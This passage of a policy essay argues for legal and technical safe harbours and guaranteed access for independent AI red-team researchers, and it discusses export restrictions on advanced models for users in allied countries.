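A researcher who tests whether a model will help an attacker sends the same requests an attacker would, so the provider may close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also have broken the terms of use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts.

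A company can easily promise not to sue good-faith researchers, but promising not to close their accounts is harder because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal to researchers they suspend. Advance approval by a university would leave out researchers without an institution, so companies should offer both. Since 2022, US prosecutors have been instructed not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

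A safe harbour protects researchers only when they use models they can already access. To get an independent tester into a tier that accepts only organisations, the law would have to guarantee access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator vets researchers, and the largest online platforms must then give them the data they need to study risks to society. A licensing body could do the same for models and let researchers work through a monitored interface without receiving the weights.

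MAIAM's two upper tiers both require structured access for auditors and for people who test models by attacking them. The June framework guarantees access only to qualified evaluators, though it would generally leave them free to publish criticism of the developer. Both would help professional auditing organisations more than a doctoral student with a new idea. Reserving some places for individuals, chosen by a body other than the provider, would correct this at little risk. That body should also decide who receives their findings first. Amazon's report on Fable ended with the model going offline worldwide, and a researcher who knows this may hesitate to report a jailbreak.

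### Users in allied countries

A hospital in Toronto has no vote in American elections and may have no practical way to challenge an American export order. The pathogen rules are narrower than the order on Fable and Mythos because they don't bar foreigners in general. The people they do bar include citizens of countries that the US government has designated as supporters of terrorism, unless those citizens are US permanent residents.

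In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and spread the economic benefits of AI. Common rules would let a developer prepare one set of tests for several governments. But a hospital or bank in an allied country would have no guarantee of access to a restricted American model. Each government would still make its own decisions, so the US could cut off its allies' access without consulting them.

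MAIAM compares its proposed international body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that let computers communicate. Companies follow those standards because their equipment otherwise wouldn't work with other companies' equipment. AI companies have no similar reason to give a foreign hospital access to a risky model, so common criteria for access would need to be backed by a treaty or a contract.

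A more modest arrangement could begin sooner. The United States could let applicants from listed allied countries qualify under the same published standard as Americans, with the same deadline and right of appeal. Their own governments could check company registers and professional records, which they know better than an American provider does. Except in an emergency, Washington would have to notify those governments before restricting a model and give hospitals and other essential services time to switch. Allies would still depend on American companies under this arrangement.
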